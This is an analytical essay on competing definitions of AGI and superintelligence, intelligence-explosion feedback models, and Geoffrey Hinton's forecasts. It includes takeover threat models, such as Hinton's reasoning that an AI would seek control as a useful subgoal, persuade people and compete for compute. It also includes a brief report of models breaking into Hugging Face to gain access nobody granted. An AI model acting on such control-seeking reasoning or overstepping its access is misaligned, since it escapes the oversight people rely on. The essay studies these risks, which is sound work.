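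Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has announced AGI twice. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* recounts that in March 2026 he pointed to the success of the AI agent OpenClaw and claimed that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. In August he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. That remark is hard to reconcile with the word "general", since any narrow system is good at certain tasks. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that he declared AGI's arrival again days after Astra's release. Huang noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. He and Brockman both profit from enthusiasm about AI, so there is good reason to ask them for a definition and evidence, though profiting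 does not make them wrong.

### Three definitions applied to the same models

The best public models in late 2026 are Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Whether they are AGI depends on the definition.

| Definition | Are they AGI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: enough breadth and depth, as in an individual human | Yes | Earlier models already did expert-level work in several fields |
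| OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not yet | The best reported score on the Remote Labor Index is still below half |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matching a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities | Almost certainly not | Full marks require lasting memory, which still looks like a weakness |

The first verdict is the most secure because its definition requires so little. The verdict on the charter's definition could change soon, and someone who counted only short, computer-based tasks might already say it is met. The third verdict is inferred, since neither model has a published score.

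*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from talking about general intelligence to talking about AGI. The distinction matters because, as the table shows, a reader could accept every step of their argument and still deny that AGI, as OpenAI's charter defines it, has arrived.

### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

If the answer depends so heavily on the definition of AGI, it may not be very useful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025). They contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project's goal, a nuclear explosion, which is obvious and has immediate effects. They argue that AGI has neither property.

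They group definitions of AGI by what each one measures, and find a fault in each group. Definitions based on effects depend as much on the world as on the system. For example, however capable an AI is, it cannot outperform medical researchers if society rightly refuses to let it run large experiments on people. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to test, because researchers cannot easily observe whether the system truly understands or plans. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that beat the benchmarks without being useful.

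Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AGI to have immediate effects. Businesses have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise, and laws have to adapt. These changes took decades with electricity and computers. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a system can do, which they call capability, from what people allow it to affect, which they call power. They think people can keep limiting an AI's power however capable it becomes. They conclude that a company's declaration that it has built AGI has no implications for business plans, safety measures or policy.

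In 2025, a declaration of AGI could still have had a large effect on one business, by changing Microsoft's rights under its contract with OpenAI. The companies had removed that clause by the time Brockman made his declaration, so it had no contractual effect. The distinction between capability and power is harder to maintain, because the models that broke into Hugging Face used their capability to gain access that nobody had given them. Human oversight may still be achievable, but it requires containment that works as well as a decision about what to allow.

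The argument about slow adoption is stronger, but it applies mainly to economic effects. A model that could carry out a serious cyberattack would do harm as soon as someone misused it, even if most offices took twenty years to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this kind of exception. They admit that they could be wrong about AI rapidly improving itself, and they recommend early warning systems for it. They add that AGI could arrive long before or long after such self-improvement, so meeting a definition of AGI would be a poor warning of it.

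Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks AGI may not be the next big breakthrough because AI's abilities are so uneven. He warned that AI may already have dangerous capabilities, so evaluators should test for those directly. People who wait for AI to match humans at everything may overlook the danger from a system that far exceeds human ability in one area.

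### AGI as a research goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) focus more on how pursuing AGI affects the field than on when it will arrive. They describe six "traps" that existed before the current enthusiasm for AGI but that they think it makes worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | Researchers share a word and assume that they share a goal |
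| Supercharging bad science | A vague goal makes claims hard to refute, so almost any result can look like progress |
| Presuming value-neutrality | A choice about which abilities matter passes for a purely technical one |
| Goal lottery | A goal wins through money, fashion or luck instead of merit |
| Generality debt | Developers promise a tool for everything and put off deciding what it is for |
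| Normalised exclusion | A few well-funded companies set goals for a technology meant to affect everyone |

Generality debt is the most original of these. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including handling many tasks, coping with unfamiliar data and accepting many kinds of input. A system can improve in one of these ways but not another, so calling it "more general" hides a decision about which kind of generality is worth having. The term also makes testing harder, because engineers normally check a product under standard operating conditions, and a system meant for any environment has no standard conditions.

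They recommend pursuing many specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and from the people AI will affect. They also consider whether researchers could define AGI better instead. They accept that Morris and colleagues' framework avoids some of the confusion by separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. But they think "intelligence" and "generality" have cultural associations that will feed hype however carefully researchers define them, and that pursuing a single unifying goal conflicts with pursuing many.

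This is a good argument against organising a whole field around AGI, but a weaker one against using the word. Researchers chased benchmark scores and neglected other disciplines before most of them talked about AGI, and they could keep doing so under another name. Forecasters can also predict when AGI will arrive without wanting it to.

### The claim that general intelligence does not exist

A more radical objection is that the term refers to nothing. Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, and so does Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, who considers human intelligence highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has replied that LeCun is confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. People are very bad at most conceivable tasks, but they can learn a huge range of those they actually meet.

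Chen and colleagues call the denial coherent but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". The philosopher Kenny Easwaran considers this the crucial step in their argument. He is not convinced by their assumption that Turing would have credited humans with general intelligence. In his 1950 paper, Turing asks whether machines can think, and he uses the word "intelligence" only once outside the title.

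If Gopnik and LeCun are right, the comment's argument fails because people do not have the general intelligence that it attributes to machines. But critics could then no longer complain that machines lack a general intelligence that people have. Their view also has little effect on definitions that list tasks. For example, a system could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter whether or not general intelligence exists.

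### Whether anyone still needs a threshold

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI "not a super-useful term", as the blogger natlikethat notes in *Why there is no AGI*. Defenders of the term can reply that contracts, laws and forecasts still have to specify when something happens. People who avoid the term often propose a substitute. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial capable intelligence", which a system would demonstrate by quickly turning $100,000 into $1 million online.

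The reply shows that people need thresholds, but not that AGI must be one of them. Microsoft and OpenAI now do without it. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This is a crude measure of danger, but a regulator can check it without deciding what intelligence is. Forecasters have the best reason to keep old definitions of AGI, since they cannot fairly score an earlier prediction against a different event. For new predictions, they can choose something more precise, as Lifland and colleagues did with SAR and TED-AI.

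OpenAI applied a narrower threshold to Astra, the "critical" level of cyber capability defined in its safety rules. A model at this level can, roughly, find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that Astra could reach this level, and restricted the model's most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

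## Superintelligence and its distance from AGI

The best models of late 2026 count as AGI under some definitions but not others. The standard definitions of superintelligence require a system to surpass people by a wide margin at nearly every mental task, and none of these models qualifies because they all still have obvious weaknesses. Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in how wide the margin must be and whether the system has to outperform individuals or large organisations.

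### Definitions since 1965

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked as a statistician on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave the classic early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He described a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", even the cleverest, which means it would have to outdo the best people in every field, from physics to poetry. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned that it could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good was more hopeful than many who now quote him, and thought human survival depended on building such a machine early.

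In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defined the term as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" allows a few exceptions, which Good's "all" does not. Bostrom distinguished three forms:

- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A mind running 10,000 times faster than a person's could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
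- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Humans have this kind of advantage over chimpanzees, who would not discover calculus however many of them worked on it.

Bostrom argued that any of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

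The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together, and a law based on the statement would have to specify which. The law would also need an earlier warning sign, because a developer might not know that a system met this description until after building it.

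In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher bar. The group, most of them at Google DeepMind, includes Legg and Hutter. They use "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" for one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the technology to that of 2010 because experts with unlimited technology could build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem. They also considered a definition under which a system is an ASI once help from a large group of people no longer improves its results. They rejected it partly because people who use AI themselves might remain helpful for a long time, which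 would push the threshold much higher.

The AI Futures Project defines an ASI as a system that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In chess, a typical grandmaster is rated about 2,500 and the best players about 2,850, so a superintelligent player would need to be 700 points higher, at about 3,550. The strongest programs have ratings at roughly that level, although on separate lists. Most work has no such scale, however. A proof is either right or wrong, and a proofreader can't do better than catch every error. For such tasks, evaluators would have to compare speed or use harder versions of the task.

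### Powerful AI and TED-AI

Two other thresholds lie between AGI and superintelligence. Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes one of them, "powerful AI", which he summarized as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

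The AI Futures Project's TED-AI has to beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but only by a small margin. In chess, for example, a rating of 2,851 would be enough. An AI could meet this threshold without being powerful AI in Amodei's sense, or the reverse. A TED-AI so expensive that its owner could run only a hundred copies would not be powerful AI. A million fast, brilliant AI scientists that were hopeless at negotiating might count as powerful AI, but they would not be TED-AI if they had many such gaps.

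How far AGI is from any of these thresholds depends mostly on a system's weakest abilities. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. Suppose a system is far better at mathematics than any human, and reaches AGI when its project management matches the median person's. It needs no further progress in mathematics to become superintelligent, but its project management still has to become far better than the best human manager's.

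### A great mathematician who is bad at office work

AI's recent results in mathematics are the best evidence of superhuman ability in a difficult intellectual field. The blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution, but Williams notes that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge announced the same day, overshadowed it. Other AI results that Genewein and colleagues list include a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups.

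Suppose a system can prove the Riemann hypothesis but falls short of a competent employee on office tasks. This is close to the real situation, since none of the models Epoch AI tested on its own staff's work met the standard it expects of employees. Such a system would not be superintelligent under any definition in this section. Office work includes too many mental tasks to be one of the exceptions that "virtually all" allows. DeepMind's Levels of AGI would classify the system's mathematical ability as superhuman but narrow, much like AlphaFold's ability to predict protein structures.

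According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), an expert mathematician, Alpöge, steered the work. He began with an easier version of the problem, then moved to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof therefore does not show how far Claude would have got without a mathematician to guide it.

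*What is AI superintelligence?* (Salim, 2024) describes a proposal that would make this case harder. It requires a superintelligence to keep producing things that people find new and can learn from, so the system would have to teach well. The Riemann proof is certainly new, but Alpöge released it as a vast body of code with no conventional paper to explain it, so mathematicians may take a long time to learn much from it.

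### A million ordinary workers

A million copies of a system that works as well as one ordinary person would not be superintelligent just because there are so many of them. Together they could answer more letters than any human, but so could Walmart's roughly two million employees, and nobody calls Walmart superintelligent. Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence requires performance far beyond that of any existing system, including large companies.

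Running many copies of a system helps most when their attempts are independent. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of a million succeeds is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. But identical copies may all make the same mistake, and if the problem needs an idea that none of them can have, all million attempts will fail.

Digital workers do have advantages that Walmart's staff lack. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI's owner can copy its memories as well as its program. If one copy spends a year learning tax law, the owner can immediately turn it into a thousand experienced tax lawyers. The copies can also share what they learn much faster than people can by talking. A million copies that share knowledge this way might become far more capable than a million separate employees.

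### An expert at a hundred times human speed

A system that only matches human experts but thinks a hundred times faster is superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, which counts speed as one form of superintelligence. It is less clear whether the system meets Good's definition or the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It does if "outperform" includes finishing sooner, but not if the word refers only to the quality of the finished work.

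One copy of the fast system would still do far less work than the experts in Genewein and colleagues' illustration. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years do 200,000 expert-years of work. The fast system does 100 expert-years of work in a calendar year, so 2,000 copies would match the experts' total in one year if they could divide the problem efficiently.

Fast thinking also helps less when the work involves waiting. Suppose a biologist spends half her time thinking and half waiting for cells to grow. If she thinks a hundred times faster, each project still takes 50.5 per cent of the original time (0.5 + 0.5/100), so she is only about twice as productive.

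| Definition | Brilliant mathematician, poor office worker | A million ordinary workers | Expert at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | Probably not | Only if speed counts |
| Bostrom | No | Not through numbers alone | Yes |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | Probably not | Only if speed counts |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | Probably not | Not as a single copy |
| AI Futures Project | No | Probably not | Only if speed counts |

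### The argument that superintelligence would follow AGI quickly

Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone, whereas the modern argument starts with a less capable system that can do the work of AI researchers, so it concerns the gap between AGI and superintelligence. A prominent recent version is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September. It defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who all wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

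The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems will become able to do all, or nearly all, of the work of AI research.
2. A company with such systems can run an enormous research workforce on the computers it already has.
3. A larger workforce improves AI software faster, even without more computer chips.
4. Better software then expands the workforce by enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
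5. The process lasts long enough, and improves enough different abilities, to produce superintelligence.

Whether AGI satisfies the first premise depends on the definition of AGI. A system that can do every job can do AI research, but one that only matches the median adult cannot, because the median adult isn't an AI researcher. AI has moved rapidly towards satisfying the premise. Chan and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. They also cite some tentative extrapolations that, by mid-2028, AI will complete research projects that take people months. But they note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

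Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the AI workforce from the number of tokens (fragments of words) that a company's computers can generate. OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ a day. In one set of tests, models used an average of 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ only thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for customers.

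### A simple model of the feedback loop

The premise about growing difficulty needs some mathematics. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research labour it can supply on a fixed stock of chips. Let *R* be all the research effort so far. A simple model has two equations:

$$S=R^{\,r},\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=kS$$

In the first equation, software quality grows as cumulative effort to the power *r*. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the total effort multiplies software quality by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. In the second equation, AI does all the research, so the rate of new effort is proportional to software quality, with constant *k*.

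To double *S*, researchers must multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work as the last. But the workforce has also doubled in the meantime. The time that each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is therefore:

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{\,1/r-1}$$

If *r* is above 1, this is less than 1 and progress speeds up. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

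| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16.2 months | 12 months | 9.5 months |
| Third | 21.7 months | 12 months | 7.6 months |
| Tenth | 174 months | 12 months | 1.5 months |
| Total for 10 doublings | 53 years | 10 years | 4.4 years |
| Total for 20 doublings | About 1,100 years | 20 years | 4.8 years |

With *r* at 1.5, each doubling takes about 79 per cent as long as the last. All the doublings together would take at most 12/(1 − 0.794), or about 58 months, however many there are. The model therefore implies infinitely good software within five years, which is impossible. Physical limits would eventually push *r* below 1, and the question is how much the software would improve before then.

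Twenty doublings would make software about a million times better. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that this could turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million superintelligent researchers at 120 times human speed. Each would surpass the top human expert by about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one. That lead is larger than the AI Futures Project's definition requires, though it applies only to research. The analysis describes its model as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and expresses little confidence in the exact figures.

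Historical data do not settle whether *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. But the 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, which would mean that progress slows down.

Chan and colleagues then calculate how fast progress could accelerate, using the averages of the central estimates. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and find that each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today. The calculation has a separate parameter, λ, for how the pace of research depends on the number of researchers working at once. Their value of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce makes research about 2.6 times as fast. That seems generous,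 because researchers often duplicate each other's work. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the economic theory behind these models takes λ to be at most 1. With λ at 1 and the same *r* of about 1.39, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. The result is much more sensitive to *r*, because no such acceleration happens if *r* is below 1.

### Objections and replies

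The model already accounts for diminishing returns, but the estimates of *r* may be biased. The historical data come from years when companies were also buying far more computing power, and some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill attribute to research may depend on those purchases. If so, *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting people who publish papers, which could bias the result in either direction. No one has tested these models at growth rates close to those of an intelligence explosion.

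Scarce computing power may be a bigger obstacle. Suppose a company has enough chips for 1,000 large experiments a month. A million AI researchers could choose better experiments and learn more from each, but they could not run more until they found ways to use less computing power per experiment. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. One counterargument is that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and that better predictions might make most large experiments unnecessary. Nobody yet knows whether this would work well enough.

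AI could also help increase the supply of computing power. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes feedback loops in which AI improves chip technology and builds more chip factories, as well as the software loop. The chip loops would relieve the shortage, but factories take years to build, so an explosion that depended on them would start more slowly.

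Experiments and training also take time. A large training run can last three months or more, but in the model with *r* at 1.5, the tenth doubling takes only six weeks. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) find possible workarounds. Developers can keep improving an existing model without training a new one from scratch, and more efficient training would shorten each run.

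Ord compares the feedback loop to a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker, where the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second because the sound takes that long to travel between them. In AI research, these delays could last months. He proves that capability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the steps shrink towards zero fast enough, which he considers very unlikely. But growth can still be faster than exponential when every step takes the same time. For example, if a new generation of AI arrives every three months, and successive generations improve software by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256, the software is 32,768 times better after one year.

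Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI does 90 per cent of the work instantly and people still do the rest at their old speed, research goes ten times faster. That is a dramatic acceleration, but research can't speed up further until AI takes over more of the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which automation is fast enough to overcome such bottlenecks, but they have no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

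The weakest premise in the argument that an intelligence explosion would lead to superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, is that the explosion would improve enough different abilities. AI research suits automation because a program can make a change, run a test and get the result quickly. Biology depends on slower and noisier feedback from the physical world. An intelligence explosion might therefore produce superhuman programmers and mathematicians long before it produced a superhuman biologist or diplomat. Superhuman AI researchers might find ways to learn such skills from much less data, but this is a hope about future discoveries that no current trend measures.

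Even if the feedback loop fails, the gap between AGI and superintelligence could be much shorter than the 1,100 years in the table, which assumes that nobody adds any chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Together these increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year, which they round down to 10. After three years at that rate, a company that could run 1,000 copies of an AGI could run a million or train a much better system. They think AI is unlikely to stop improving near the human level, particularly if the comparison includes large groups of AIs working together. The growth in spending cannot continue forever, but it doesn't depend on AI doing its own research.

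### What Chan and colleagues ask governments to do

Chan and colleagues think that the productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. They take seriously the possibility that AI research will be fully automated within a few years.

They see three main dangers. Dangerous abilities could arrive faster than society can prepare for them. For example, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine. Humans could also lose control of AI systems, particularly if a badly behaved system helps to build its successors. Finally, a company or government could turn a small lead into overwhelming power over its rivals, or over the institutions meant to restrain it. An intelligence explosion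 could also bring medical cures and other benefits years or decades sooner.

They first recommend that governments consider making companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. Much of the relevant evidence exists only inside the companies, and economists need the spending figures to estimate *r* properly. Governments should also develop ways to slow or stop automated research, such as safety requirements, limits on how much capabilities can increase in a given period, and options for data centres to pause particular work. They should prepare emergency plans and legal safeguards in advance, because an explosion could be over before a legislature finished its normal debate.

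These measures need a trigger, but Chan and colleagues admit that they do not have a precise one. They leave it to future work to define "intelligence explosion" as a measurable event. Until someone does, a company and its regulator could look at the same figures and disagree about whether an explosion had started.

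## What Geoffrey Hinton has predicted

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In his best-known forecast, from February 2024, he gave AI an even chance of becoming smarter than people within 20 years. By November 2026 he was talking about ten years. He has also put the risk that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Reports often conflate this estimate with his forecasts of when AI will become smarter than people.

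### Three events

Hinton has made separate forecasts about AI becoming smarter than people, AI trying to take control, and human extinction. None of these has to lead to another, because an AI smarter than people might never seek power, and an attempt to take control might fail or leave people alive.

He expects conflict over control because an AI that can plan has to set itself smaller goals on the way to a large one. MIT Sloan reports his worry that it would soon find control "a very good subgoal because it helps you achieve other goals". An AI told to cut a hospital's costs, for example, could cut them further if it also ran the hospital. An AI might not need force to gain control. Fortune (2024) quotes his prediction that AI systems will be "very good at convincing people", because they will have learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. In a 2025 interview with the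 British radio station LBC, he said that if one of several superintelligences had even a slight desire for more copies of itself, they would end up competing for computing power, and could develop the hostility to outsiders that humans inherited from warring bands of apes.

Hinton told the Associated Press in April 2024 that he uses "AGI" for AI that is at least as good as humans at "nearly all of the cognitive things that humans do", and that he prefers to talk about superintelligence, meaning AGIs that are better than humans. This is a lower bar than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires AI to exceed people greatly. Under his own definitions, Hinton must expect AGI at least as early as superintelligence, so quoting his superintelligence forecast of "50 per cent within 20 years" as a forecast for AGI makes him sound more sceptical than he is.

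| Date | Event | Probability | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI smarter than people | None given | 5 to 20 years |
| February 2024 | AI smarter than people | 50% | 20 years |
| May 2024 | AI trying to take control | 50% | 5 to 20 years |
| June 2024 | AI smarter than people | About 50% | 20 years |
| December 2024 | Human extinction | 10–20% | 30 years |
| April 2025 | AI taking control | 10–20% | None given |
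| August 2025 | AI smarter than people | None given | 5 to 20 years |
| October 2026 | Human extinction | 10% is "not unreasonable" | 10 years |
| November 2026 | AI smarter than people | "Maybe" | 10 years |

### From decades to "5 to 20 years"

Hinton used to think that superintelligence was a distant prospect. In 2015 he told *The New Yorker* that he did not expect it before 2070. When he left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he had thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did. According to the *New Statesman*, he had described a sharper change of mind to an audience in Cambridge, saying he had long believed that machine intelligence could not surpass biological intelligence, but that "a few months ago, I suddenly changed my mind". His 2015 remark fits the *Times* account better, because it treated superintelligence as distant rather than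 impossible.

In March 2023, Hinton told CBS News that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and now thought it might take 20 years or less. This is one of the few timeframes he has given for something like AGI. In early May he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted "5 to 20 years but without much confidence", and that he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people.

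An interview from the same week shows how easily the two events can be treated as one. The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* introduces the subject as AGI, which it defines as AI at least as competent as a human thinker. But Hinton himself talks about AI that is "smarter than us", and he says "many people" expect it soon. He then gives the range as "maybe twenty years, maybe five years".

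### The statements of 2024

Hinton gave the Romanes Lecture, an annual public lecture at Oxford, on 19 February 2024. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying that AI would get smarter than people "maybe in the next 20 years, I'd say with a probability of 0.5". He added that it would probably be *much* smarter within a hundred years, which is closer to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. He therefore left room for decades between AI that is slightly better than people and AI that is far better. The lecture was mainly about control. The University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) reports that he discussed how to prevent digital intelligence from taking control of humans and wiping them out, which he treated as a separate problem from how soon it would surpass them.

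In May he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that "between five and 20 years from now" there was "a probability of half" that people would have to confront AI trying to take over. This could mean either that there is a 50% chance of it happening within that 15-year window, or that the cumulative probability reaches 50% at some point during the window. In both cases he was forecasting an attempted takeover, which might fail.

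The figure is surprisingly high compared with the one from February. Hinton gave a probability of about a half both to AI becoming smarter than people within 20 years and to a serious attempt within 20 years. If only an AI smarter than people could make such an attempt, he would have to think one was almost certain to follow soon after AI surpassed people. More likely, he was using "half" loosely, or he thought less capable systems might also try.

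In June he again forecast when AI would become more intelligent than people, telling the Canadian channel BNN Bloomberg that there was roughly an even chance of it happening in the next 20 years. The Nobel announcement in October brought more interviews, in which he mostly reported what other people thought. At a press conference at the University of Toronto, he did not repeat his own figure but said that quite a few good researchers expected this within 20 years, while others thought it would happen sooner or much later.

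On 27 December he appeared on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme. Sajid Javid, a former British chancellor who was guest-editing the programme, asked whether he still put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten. Hinton replied "10% to 20%", which *The Guardian* described as the chance of extinction within three decades. He also said that most experts expected AI smarter than people within about the next 20 years. A reader could easily mistake the 10 to 20 per cent, which is his estimate of the risk of catastrophe, for the chance that superintelligence will arrive.

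### What the dates imply

"50 per cent within 20 years" gives only one point on a probability curve. The simplest way to fill in the rest is to assume that superintelligence has the same chance of arriving in every year that it has not yet arrived. If *p* is the yearly chance, then (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.5, so *p* is about 3.4 per cent. The chance of arrival within *t* years is:

$$F(t)=1-2^{-t/20}$$

This gives about 16 per cent within five years and 29 per cent within ten.

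Hinton gave no probability for his range of "5 to 20 years", so readers must assume one. The natural centre of the range is its geometric mean, √(5 × 20), or 10 years, because 10 is twice the lower end and half the upper end. Using the ordinary average, 12.5 years, implies that the forecast is equally likely to be wrong by 7.5 years in either direction, which fits poorly with an event that might be delayed for a very long time. With a median of 10 years, the rest of the forecast depends on how much probability Hinton meant the range to contain. The table uses a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each doubling of time takes up the same space.

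| Superintelligence within | 50% within 20 years, constant yearly chance | "5 to 20 years" contains half the probability | "5 to 20 years" contains 80% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 16% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 years | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 years | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 30 years | 65% | 86% | 98% |

Hinton's median forecast in February 2024 was twice as far away as the one he gave in May 2023. He gave no sign of having changed his mind, and he warned in 2023 that he lacked confidence, so the difference is weak evidence that he became more cautious. His statements support only a median somewhere between 10 and 20 years.

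Assuming a constant yearly chance also has the odd consequence that, if superintelligence has not arrived by 2034, it still has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within the next 20 years, regardless of any progress made in the first ten. If AI is making steady progress towards superintelligence, the yearly chance should rise, which would make arrival in the first five years less likely than 16 per cent.

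### What the risk estimate means

The 10 to 20 per cent figure has circulated in two versions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, gives it as the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years. Fortune has also described it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity *after* someone develops superintelligence. The second version has no time limit, and it implies a smaller overall risk because superintelligence may not arrive.

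The constant-chance formula gives superintelligence a 65 per cent chance of arriving within 30 years. If the risk of extinction after arrival is 10 to 20 per cent, the overall risk within 30 years is at most 65 per cent of that, or about 6 to 13 per cent. If instead the overall risk is 10 to 20 per cent, and only a superintelligence could cause extinction, the risk after arrival must be at least 15 to 31 per cent.

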